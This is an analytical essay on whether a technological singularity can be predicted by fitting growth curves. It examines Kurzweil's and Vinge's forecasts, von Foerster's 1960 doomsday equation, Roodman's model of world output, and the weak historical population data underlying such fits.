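# Can a technological singularity be predicted from growth trends? The forecasts and the data behind them

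## What a singularity forecast claims and how growth curves work

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. Writers have proposed dates for it since the 1960s. Many of these dates come from fitting a curve to past measurements of a quantity such as computing power or economic output, then finding the year in which the curve reaches a chosen level or goes to infinity. Whether this method can work depends on how the forecaster defines "singularity". It also depends on the choice of curve, because growth curves that closely match each other over the past can give completely different forecasts.

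### One word, several events

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. In this long obituary of his friend, one of the founders of modern computing, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation they had about the acceleration of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence and gave no mechanism or date.

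The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

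In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, which would bring only "a glut of technical riches". He listed four possible routes to the singularity: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He acknowledged that AI enthusiasts had been saying for thirty years that it was thirty years away, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

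The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word for a period. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a time when technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person, by the end of the 2020s. He put the Singularity itself at around 2045, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. He kept the year in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Its publisher, Penguin, says that by 2045 people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold, and adds, "This is the Singularity." A 2024 TIME profile also defines his Singularity as the merger of humans with AI. Kurzweil had already written about a merger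 in the 2005 book, so he did not change his definition. But a reader checking the forecast in 2045 could look for an upheaval in human life, a level of computing power or a device in people's heads, and the result might depend on which they chose.

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both declared that the singularity had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that nobody making the announcement had defined it. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he considered whether AI growth was beyond human control, whether people had merged with AI, whether the future had become impossible to foresee, and whether Good's ultraintelligent machine existed, and he answered no each time. His answer on the merger is close to plain observation. His answer on Good's machine depends on what AI systems could do when he wrote, and that changes fast.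 Someone who preferred von Neumann's looser wording could accept every fact in the post and still agree with Altman that the singularity had arrived.

Vinge's forecast has the same weakness, even though it gives exact years, the last of which is 2030. His first route requires a machine more intelligent than people, while his third might require only a person working closely with a computer. Vinge thought that in 1993 someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Until someone specifies which route counts and how to measure it, people could still disagree after 2030 about whether the forecast came true.

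### A trilemma about the concept

A philosophical critique from 2023 uses this looseness to argue against the concept itself. It claims that the word "singularity" has a literal meaning, a metaphorical meaning, or no meaning, and that each option is a problem for the people who use it.

In the literal, mathematical sense, a singularity is a point where a function is no longer well defined. The function 1/x, for example, grows without limit as x approaches zero and has no value at zero. Some formulas in physics also produce infinities. General relativity gives infinite density at the centre of a black hole, and a simple formula for water circling a drain (speed equals a constant divided by the distance from the centre) gives infinite speed in the middle. The critic holds that such infinities are artefacts of the formulas and probably never occur in nature, so a forecast of a literal singularity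 would probably be wrong.

The drain example supports the other side more than the critic allows. Water one centimetre from the centre moves about ten times as fast as water ten centimetres out. The formula fails only very close to the centre, and the water's speed would matter to someone floating in the basin before they reached that point. Similarly, some defenders expect growth far beyond human levels in a short time, but no infinity. The critic replies that they can't rely on the formula while rejecting the infinity it predicts. That seems a fair objection to anyone who treats the date of the infinity as the date of an event, but much less fair to someone who uses the formula only over the range where it fits. Kurzweil writes that growth rates will stay finite and that the break in history will be only apparent.

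Good's definition has unclear borderline cases, but it still has a meaning. People can argue sensibly about whether a given machine outdoes every human at every intellectual task, and they can name results that would show it does not. The critic argues that the word means nothing, so claims about a coming singularity are unfalsifiable and researchers should drop the term. That objection is fair when forecasters never choose a meaning.

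Most forecasters hold the metaphorical reading, in which the singularity is an enormous but finite upheaval. Their case rests on trends that appear to grow exponentially. The critic objects that the same data fit an S-curve equally well, so they can't show whether growth will continue exponentially or level off.

### Exponential growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. A quantity that starts at y₀ and grows at rate g has, after t years, the size

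y(t) = y₀ · e^(g·t)

Its doubling time, the time it takes to double at its current rate of growth, stays the same throughout. Two measurements are enough to work one out:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(ratio)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and the ratio is the later measurement divided by the earlier one. If a quantity grows eightfold in six years, its doubling time is 6 × 0.693 / 2.079, or two years. This is an average over the interval. Two measurements cannot show whether the doublings sped up or slowed down.

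An exponential curve gets very large, but it is finite at every date, so it contains no singularity. It also has no "knee", the point at which, in Kurzweil's account, an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. The physicist Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the apparent bend moves along the curve when the chart's vertical scale changes. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, an exponential is a straight line. To get a date from it, a forecaster has to choose a level that the curve does not supply and declare that level decisive.

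Kurzweil claims that the growth rate of information technology itself rises exponentially, because a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money. This kind of "double" exponential eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential, but it also stays finite at every date.

### Hyperbolic growth

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with the size already reached, and the formula does arrive at infinity on a definite date, a finite-time singularity. A larger economy might, for instance, produce more inventions, which make it grow faster. The standard way to write this is

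dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount that y gains per unit of time. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, g = s · y^B. The constant s scales this rate, and B determines how strongly the rate depends on y. If B is 0, the rate is always s and the growth is exponential. If B is above 0, every doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B.

The time left before infinity follows in two steps. Differentiating g gives dg/dt = B · g². That is equivalent to saying that 1/g falls by B every year, in a straight line. At 3% growth, 1/g starts at 33.3, and when it reaches zero the growth rate is infinite. So

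time to infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

With growth starting at 3% and B = 0.55, this comes to 1/0.0165, or about 61 years. The table shows other values of B with the same starting growth rate.

| B | First doubling takes | Growth rate after 20 years | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1 years | 3.0% | never |
| 0.05 | 22.7 years | 3.1% | about 667 years |
| 0.1 | 22.3 years | 3.2% | about 333 years |
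| 0.55 | 19.2 years | 4.5% | about 61 years |

With B = 0.55, the first doubling takes 19.2 years, the second 13.1 and the third 9.0. Each takes about two thirds as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 61 years. A well-known argument for runaway AI uses the same arithmetic with B = 1. Suppose that machines as capable as people need two years to double the speed of computers. Once they run twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would then take four years in total.

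The first three rows are hard to tell apart in real data. Halving B from 0.1 to 0.05 delays infinity by more than three centuries, and setting it to 0 removes it. But after twenty years the three growth rates differ by only a tenth or two of a percentage point. An ordinary recession moves economic growth by far more than that, so a few decades of data can hardly determine B when its true value is small. The date also depends on the current growth rate. With B = 0.55, infinity arrives after 91 years if growth is 2%, instead of 61 years if it is 3%. Forecasters who fit hyperbolas therefore use very long records, as the physicist Heinz von Foerster did in 1960 with a fit to world population that becomes infinite in late 2026. Even then, we can conclude from the infinity only that the growth law must fail by that date at the latest, not what will replace it.

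### Logistic growth, and why early data cannot show a ceiling

In logistic growth the rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room is left. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply freely at first and then run short of grass. The formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t−t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint in time and α sets the steepness. The result is an S-curve. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is tiny beside the other term, and the formula reduces to M · e^(α(t−t₀)), which is an ordinary exponential.

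How soon an observer could tell the exponential from the S-curve depends on the gap between them. If p is the share of the ceiling the S-curve has reached, the exponential exceeds the S-curve by p/(1−p) of the S-curve's current level. Modis tabulated this gap, and some of his values appear below. He describes the gaps as fractions of the final ceiling, but his figures are correct only as fractions of the S-curve's level at the time. The last column is calculated by simple division.

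| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential exceeds S-curve by | Ceiling as a multiple of present level |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0% | 11.1% | 10 |
| 13.0% | 15.0% | 7.7 |
| 19.8% | 24.7% | 5.1 |
| 33.2% | 49.7% | 3.0 |
| 50.0% | 100.0% | 2.0 |

Modis takes 15% as the gap at which nobody could still confuse the two processes, and the gap gets that large only when growth reaches about 13% of the ceiling. But on a logarithmic chart that spans a factor of a million, a 15% gap takes up about one hundredth of the height, and the scatter in most technological data would hide it. Observers also never have the true exponential to compare with, so they fit one to the data they have, and the fitted curve lies closer to the data than the true exponential would.

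Modis uses cumulative US oil production as an example. From 1859 to 1951, an exponential fitted the figures about as well as an S-curve did. The two curves diverged only when cumulative production had reached roughly 20% of the ceiling he fitted. Little time remains once the bend is visible. Growth from 13% of the ceiling to the midpoint takes about 2.7 of the original doubling times, so for a technology that doubles every two years, the warning would come between five and six years before the midpoint.

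Kurzweil uses a parable about lily pads to show that people underestimate exponential growth. The pads double in number every few days. A lake's owner sees them covering less than 1% of the water, goes on holiday, and returns to find that seven doublings have filled the lake and killed his fish. People do underestimate exponential growth, but the parable fits an S-curve better than it fits Kurzweil's argument, because the pads stop spreading once they cover the lake.

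The 2023 critique is therefore right about the data, at least for any process still below a tenth or so of its ceiling. The critique also argues that the S-curve is the better bet, because logistic growth is a law of nature and nobody has given a reason to exempt technology from it. This argument is much weaker, because even if logistic growth is a law, it implies only that there is a ceiling, not how high it is. A metaphorical singularity requires growth only up to some level. An S-curve with a ceiling a million times the present level would allow enormous growth before the slowdown became noticeable, while a ceiling ten times the present level would probably be too low for a singularity.

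The dispute depends on the height of the ceiling, which neither side has measured. Kurzweil grants that exponential trends end, but he places the end after the Singularity and expects a new technology to begin its own S-curve whenever an old one flattens. Modis replies that such a chain of small S-curves lies inside a larger one, which flattens too. He also argues that a process with a serious effect on society must already have reached somewhere between 7% and 13% of its ceiling, which leaves at most a fourteenfold increase to come. That limit would rule out Kurzweil's numbers, but it depends on how one defines the start of serious effects, and Modis himself calls that definition subjective, with large uncertainties. Defenders of S-curves also concede that the usual fitting programs tend to set the ceiling too low. The data therefore support a forecast of imminent slowdown no better than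 one of continued acceleration.

### From a measurement to a date

A forecast based on a trend has five parts, and it can go wrong at any of them. The first is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for something that is not, such as computing speed per dollar in place of machine intelligence. The second is a set of measurements of the proxy. The third is a curve fitted to those measurements, and the fourth is an extrapolation, which extends the curve beyond the last data point. The fifth is a link, a reason to believe that the singularity happens when the proxy reaches a particular value.

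Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 shows how much depends on the later parts. As AI Impacts reconstructs the argument, a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. The world will by then be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's purchases will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ computations per second and a year's production will be a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

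The extrapolation from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ is a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. Fitting them into fourteen years requires an average doubling time of less than six months. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the doubling time was then about a year. His date therefore depends on double-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the doubling time stayed at one year, the same increase would take thirty years and arrive around 2060.

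AI Impacts could find no clear reason why the threshold for the Singularity should be a billion times human capacity, or why matching human capacity in the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. The figure might make some sense as an upper bound, but using it to date the Singularity is a choice. Choosing human capacity instead would put the date more than a decade earlier with the same data. Kurzweil also concedes that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expects the software to come from an understanding of the brain, which he says is growing exponentially, but AI Impacts notes that the argument never puts this progress into years or compares it with hardware progress.

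Scores on ability tests are a closer proxy for intelligence than computing speed is, but a set of tests covers only the abilities that its designers thought to include. A system could match human performance on every test and still lack an ability that the tests leave out.

Vinge's forecast had the same five parts. His trend was the steady improvement of hardware, which he compared with the computing power of the brain. That was the weakest part, and he acknowledged the uncertainty, since nobody could measure the brain's computing power. He reports that at a workshop in 1992, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most expected hardware to match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than people generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor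 of ten billion. If hardware doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings and would have machines matching the brain by 2012, while a ten-billionfold increase takes thirty-three and would delay the match until 2058. Vinge thought that if the second minority was right, the Singularity might never come, because engineers would fail to automate the design work that keeps hardware improving and the curve would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

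## Historical series of world population and output

Only world population and gross world product (the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year) have records long enough for fitting a hyperbola. The older figures in both records are rough estimates. Researchers have fitted curves to these records that reach infinity in 2026 (a date that has passed), 2047 and 2052.

### The doomsday equation

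In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

They started from the usual treatment of animal populations, in which crowding slows growth and the numbers level off along an S-curve, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. People differ from flies, the three authors argued, because they communicate. They can form coalitions until the whole species plays as one team against nature, and a larger team may play better. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

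growth rate = a₀ · N^(1/k)

The constants a₀ and k have to come from data. This is the hyperbolic law with B equal to 1/k, and its solution is

N = K / τ^k

where τ is the time left until doomsday and K is another constant. The growth rate at any moment is k/τ, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" uses 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, taken from a literature search after excluding any that seemed to copy another. It fits the curve by least squares, which picks the constants that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. The fit puts doomsday at 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, with k at 0.990 ± 0.009 and K at 1.79 × 10¹¹. The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, B is also close to 1, and the population doubles each time the time left until doomsday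 halves.

The choice of 13 November 2026 as the exact day was a joke. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out that it is von Foerster's 115th birthday. The calculated figure, 2026.87, corresponds to any day from 12 to 16 November, and its margin of error is more than five years either way. That margin measures how far the scatter in the data could move the date if the hyperbolic law is correct, and doesn't account for the possibility that the law is wrong.

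To show how robust the date was, von Foerster and colleagues claimed that, with their formula and the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. They called the calculations simple and did not print them. This is a weak hindcast (a test in which a method gets only old data) because they chose the formula after seeing eleven more centuries of growth than Charlemagne had. He would also have needed world population figures for 800, which nobody had.

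The economist Javier Birchenall gave a counterexample in an essay that *Science* published in October 2026. According to extracts in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the Neolithic, when farming began, would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000. So whether an early observer would have got the date right depends on when that observer lived.

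The three authors also thought their extrapolation modest because, in years, it went only 4% beyond the last observation. But it covers infinitely many doublings of the population, the first of which would take from 1958 until about 1993. For fun, they ran the formula backwards too, which put the first human being (N = 1) about 200 billion years ago, more than eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe.

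### How long the forecast held

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and von Foerster's team defended it as if it were entirely serious, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Other readers joined in the joke. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian MacEachern found from von Foerster's papers that he had written a withering reply to one letter before learning that its author was joking too. Von Foerster also made a serious argument for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and calculated that keeping the population steady would require cutting the birth rate by about half.

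The curve matched world population well for three decades. Birchenall writes that it was consistently more accurate than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. *Science* ran follow-ups in 1975 and 1987, which Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists as "Is Doomsday on Target?" and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the 1960 formula's mid-year values with round-number population milestones from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

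| Year | World population | Value of the 1960 formula |
|---|---|---|
| about 1800 | 1 billion | 0.83 billion |
| 1927 | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 2022 | 8 billion | 42 billion |

The population fell below the forecast in the mid-1990s. SciTechDaily dates this to around 1993, but according to a 2010 talk abstract from the Canadian Mathematical Society, the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994. On either account, the forecast held for roughly one doubling of the population after its data ended.

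The growth rate departed from the formula before the totals did. Under the formula, the rate has to keep rising, from 1.7% a year in 1968 to 2.5% in 1988 and 4.5% in 2005. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had since halved. Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024) shows it falling from 1.8% to 1.25% between about 1988 and 2005. The acceleration therefore stopped about 25 years before the total dropped below the curve. The population was 12% ahead of the curve in 1974, and it took two decades of slower growth to erase that lead. Someone who checked only the totals in 1987 would have concluded that the forecast was holding, although the growth rate had already stopped following the formula.

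The formula broke down because the earlier growth had come from more children surviving, thanks to better food, sanitation and medicine, rather than from people having many more children than their ancestors. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, told the Tiroler Tageszeitung that this source of acceleration runs out once child mortality is low, since deaths cannot fall below zero. After that, only more births could speed up growth, and births have biological limits that the formula leaves out. By November 2025 the formula required growth of 99% a year. To reach that rate, every woman and girl on Earth would have had to bear about two children in twelve months, even if nobody had died.

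Birth rates fell instead. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the usual explanations: family planning, the education of women, better contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, which meant that parents no longer needed many births to be sure of surviving children. The world birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is close to the cut von Foerster had asked for, and it fell mostly without the controls he had in mind.

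Experts disagree about whether anyone could have known that population growth would slow. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", and that nobody at the time knew the peak in growth was near. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told the magazine that there had never been any reason to expect such fast growth to continue, and that population specialists of the day understood this. Spears has the better case on the forecast of an infinite population, which was impossible from the start. Cohen seems right about the timing, since von Foerster's curve proved more accurate than many professional projections.

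The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, had arranged a doomsday conference for that day, and Birchenall's essay supplied much of the commentary. He found nothing wrong with the mathematics but thought it was a mistake to treat a passing phase of demographic history as a universal law. He thinks people who now fear an empty planet are repeating that mistake. As a joke, he applied Japan's present rate of natural decrease, 0.77% a year, to the whole world and concluded that the last human would be gone by 5 May 3108. A steady decline at that rate would leave about two million people alive on that date, so the joke must rest on some further assumption. He gave a similar warning about AI forecasts, arguing that rapid progress may be real and important without being on course to accelerate forever.

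Ediev was less critical of the curve. He thought it might have fit the data for so long because of a real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge, which keeps more people alive. Economists had been working on that idea for decades.

### From counting people to counting output

The economist Michael Kremer formalized the feedback in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. He argued that any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a physical tool such as a plough. If each person has some small chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions for everyone to use, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. For most of history, better technology mainly increased the population and barely raised incomes, so population rose in step with technology. Together, these two links make the population's growth rate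 proportional to its size, which provides a mechanism for von Foerster's result, B = 1. Kremer compared this prediction with population figures going back a million years.

The forecast failed because the second link in the mechanism, from better technology to more people, broke in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. But the first link may still hold if greater wealth, rather than a larger population, supports research, so later authors studied output instead of population. In 2000, Robin Hanson, also an economist, became the first to study output over such a long period, using estimates compiled by Brad DeLong. He described history as a series of separate exponential eras (foraging, farming, industry), each with a much shorter doubling time than the one before. He suggested that if another such jump came, the world economy might double every few days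 or weeks, though he had very few past jumps from which to estimate the size of the next.

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette used a single accelerating curve and put the singularity at 2052 ± 10 years. In a passage that Roodman quotes, they wrote that points where such a curve becomes infinite "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition", much as a formula may break down at the temperature where water boils.

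Their date is a quarter of a century later than von Foerster's, and newer data can push such a date back. With B = 1, the time to infinity is 1 divided by the current growth rate. At the peak rate of 2.1% in 1968, this gives 48 years, or 2016. By 2020 the rate had halved, which gives 95 years, or about 2115. If growth were hyperbolic, the calculation would give the same date in any year.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

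David Roodman's analysis for the foundation Open Philanthropy is the most careful of these exercises. He chose gross world product because he thought it measured the capacity to innovate better than population does. His series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019, leaving out earlier figures that he considered too conjectural. In 1990 dollars, the series begins at $1.6 billion (4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year) and ends at $73.6 trillion.

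With output on a logarithmic scale, Roodman's series curves sharply away from the straight line that exponential growth would produce. He then put time on a logarithmic scale as well, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 are equally spaced. On this chart the points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. Some of this smoothness comes from the scale. The first 9,000 years take up the same width as the 90 years from 1947 to 2037, so a slump of several centuries in antiquity takes up very little space.

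A smooth curve also leaves out accidents such as the Black Death. Earlier authors had usually treated these as errors around a fixed path, as if the world returned to the path after each one. In Roodman's model, each accident affects everything that comes later. Output follows the hyperbolic law on average, but a random shock pushes it up or down at every moment, and growth continues from the new level. A plague shrinks the economy, which slows innovation and delays the takeoff.

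Roodman fitted the model to his series and used it to simulate 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In one, output went to infinity before 3000 BCE, and in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. Real history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the runs. Nearly every run ended in infinity, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make that outcome merely possible. Starting from the output of 2019, the model reached infinity at a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and had a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of never reaching it.

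Roodman's range of 2031 to 2063 covers future shocks and the imprecision of the fitted constants. As he states in a footnote, it does not cover the chance that the model has the wrong structure, which seems the larger risk. He estimates B at about 0.55. World output roughly doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, with his B, output would become infinite 49 years later, in about 2068, which is outside his range.

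The gap arises because expected growth in the model depends only on the size of the economy. On the fitted line, an economy as large as that of 2019 should have been growing at about 6.5%. Under the model, the slower growth of recent decades is a run of bad luck that could end at any moment. The line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, and output would have to grow by about 11% a year from 2019 to match it.

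Roodman tested the model at 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. For each date, he fitted it only to earlier data, simulated many paths to that date, and recorded the percentile at which the actual figure fell. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, in no particular order. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier boom. The four results since 1990 were all low. Roodman notes that growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted, and that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier. Several consecutive misses in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. They suggest that industrialisation broke the earlier pattern and that the pattern has changed again since.

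Roodman still thinks the accelerating curve should be taken seriously, because standard economics can produce it. In Robert Solow's Nobel-winning growth model, output comes from labour, capital, skills and technology, and people reinvest part of it in capital and skills. Solow let technology improve at a fixed rate from outside the model, which keeps long-run growth steady. Roodman let people reinvest output in technology and labour too. His simple example starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment raises every input to two units. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. Reinvestment also quadruples, so in the next generation each input rises by four units, from two to six, and output rises to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in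 the second.

Solow joked that predicting a quantity will eventually pass any limit is quite different from predicting that it will do so before Christmas. Roodman replies that real innovations take time to spread, which rules out an actual infinity but still permits enormous growth. When he adds natural resources that economic activity uses up, the economy in his model takes off, exhausts the resources and collapses. He concludes that a system whose growth depends on its size is unstable and may shoot up or crash, and he considers AI the most plausible route to another upward burst. This claim is much looser than a forecast of 2047. It also depends on the assumption that output can be used to increase every input, but richer societies have stopped turning their wealth into more people.

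### Where the ancient numbers come from

All of these fits rely on figures for periods with few population counts. Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became common only in the nineteenth. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so estimates of world output for that period are little more than population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income per person. Errors in the population figures therefore cause errors in the output series.

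Many of the population figures come from one book, the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for the general public. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how the two arrived at their numbers. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and nothing to calculate from for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they printed estimates for both. Their series for Burma starts in 400 BCE, although their sources were a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards.

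Where McEvedy and Jones had no evidence, they often copied figures between countries. In their estimates, Afghanistan has exactly half the population of Iran in every year before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. Population growth between the years 1 and 1000 is the same for 35% of countries. In other places they seem to have chosen a round growth rate and calculated the population from it, or guessed how many people a certain type of economy could feed.

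The way they estimated the world total is more worrying for anyone fitting a curve to it. They defended their estimate for the year 1, which was 100 million below the accepted figure for the year 1000, by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed on. Guinnane cites demographers who called this a dangerous circularity. A researcher who later finds a smooth rising curve in the ancient population figures is partly finding the assumption used to estimate them.

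McEvedy and Jones had an exponential curve in mind, with a constant growth rate, so they did not build in a hyperbola directly. But a low figure for the year 1 makes growth look slower before that year and faster after it, as it would on a hyperbola. Suppose, in round numbers, that the population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 150 million in the year 1 and 450 million in 1500. The average doubling time then falls from about 1,900 years in the first period to about 950 in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 was 225 million, half as much again, the doubling times become about 1,700 and 1,500 years, and the acceleration nearly disappears. An error of that size is quite possible. Estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact once ranged from 1.2 to 18 million, and later work has narrowed the range only to between 1.2 and 6.1 million.

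Errors in the country figures largely cancel in the world total if they are independent. If the estimates for a hundred countries of equal size are each wrong by about 30%, some too high and some too low, the total will typically be wrong by only about 3%. But if every figure relies on the same mistaken growth rate, the errors all go in the same direction, and the total is wrong by 30% too, however many countries are included. McEvedy and Jones also rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones, so the size of the error depends on the size of the population, which standard statistical methods usually assume is not the case.

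Angus Maddison, whose tables of historical population and income are a standard source in economics, wrote that he used McEvedy and Jones extensively for the years before 1500. He kept most of their country figures, changing 23% for the year 1000 and 40% for 1500. Some of his changes were large. For example, he doubled their estimate of Peru's population in the year 1000. For Africa he preferred their estimates to older ones because theirs assumed "a more dynamic growth process". Guinnane objects that neither Maddison nor the atlas offers independent evidence about the African economy. In such cases, economists used population figures as evidence about the economy when those figures were themselves based on a belief about the economy.

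Von Foerster's team, writing in 1960, could not have used the atlas, and they tried to remove copied estimates. Their check could catch one author citing another, but not several authors making the same assumption. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben observed that most historians of world population fill the gaps in the ancient record by assuming more or less regular exponential growth. The 7% gap between the estimates and the curve is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates themselves, so shared assumptions probably explain a good deal of the close fit.

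Kremer's figures go further back and are based on even less evidence. The researcher Ben Garfinkel traced their sources for *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, every estimate Kremer used for 10,000 to 400 BCE comes from a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier.

### Steady acceleration or one change of pace

Garfinkel examined whether the growth rate has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. His evidence included newer archaeological series, some of which estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. He found almost no support for a long hyperbolic trend, and the best-founded series were weak evidence against it. Everyone agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains this at least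 as well as a law that held for ten thousand years. Farming societies depended on muscle, wood and wind, did almost no organised research and put most of their people to work on the land. Industrial societies differ on all these points, so a step from one growth rate to another would not be very surprising. If there was such a step, the record does not imply that growth must keep accelerating.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable. He replied that discarding them removes a point in favour of steady acceleration, but also one of the main points against it, since growth in that period was slower than a smooth hyperbola predicts. He thought the remaining data, especially the better data since 1500, fit continuous acceleration much more closely than a few separate exponentials. Separate eras also need more adjustable numbers,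 which makes a good fit less impressive. Random shocks in a model like Roodman's also produce bursts of growth that a historian could easily take for revolutions.

Garfinkel answered that a transition spread over several centuries would also look like acceleration, so the data since 1500 cannot be used to choose between the two accounts. The data also reflect at least one historical accident, the spread of maize and potatoes from the Americas to Europe, Asia and Africa after 1492, which probably caused part of the population growth that followed.

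Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, the value that von Foerster and Kremer found. A singularity requires only that B be above 0, because any positive value leads to infinity at a finite date. Roodman is right about that, and rejecting B = 1 does not count against his own estimate of 0.55. But the old data do not establish that B is positive. When Garfinkel fitted the population figures up to 1700, the plausible values ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes 0, which would mean plain exponential growth. Roodman's higher estimate must therefore get much of its support from the centuries after 1700, the period that a one-off transition would explain.

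Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than informal argument. He found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he took seriously the possibility that all of them are in the past. But he did not accept that episodes rule out an explosion, and pointed to Hanson, who had treated growth as a series of separate eras and still expected very large changes within a century. A hyperbola implies a date, however unreliable, but a history of two or three jumps provides no formula for the time of the next one, so Hanson had to estimate it from the spacing of the few he could count.

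## Lists of milestones in history

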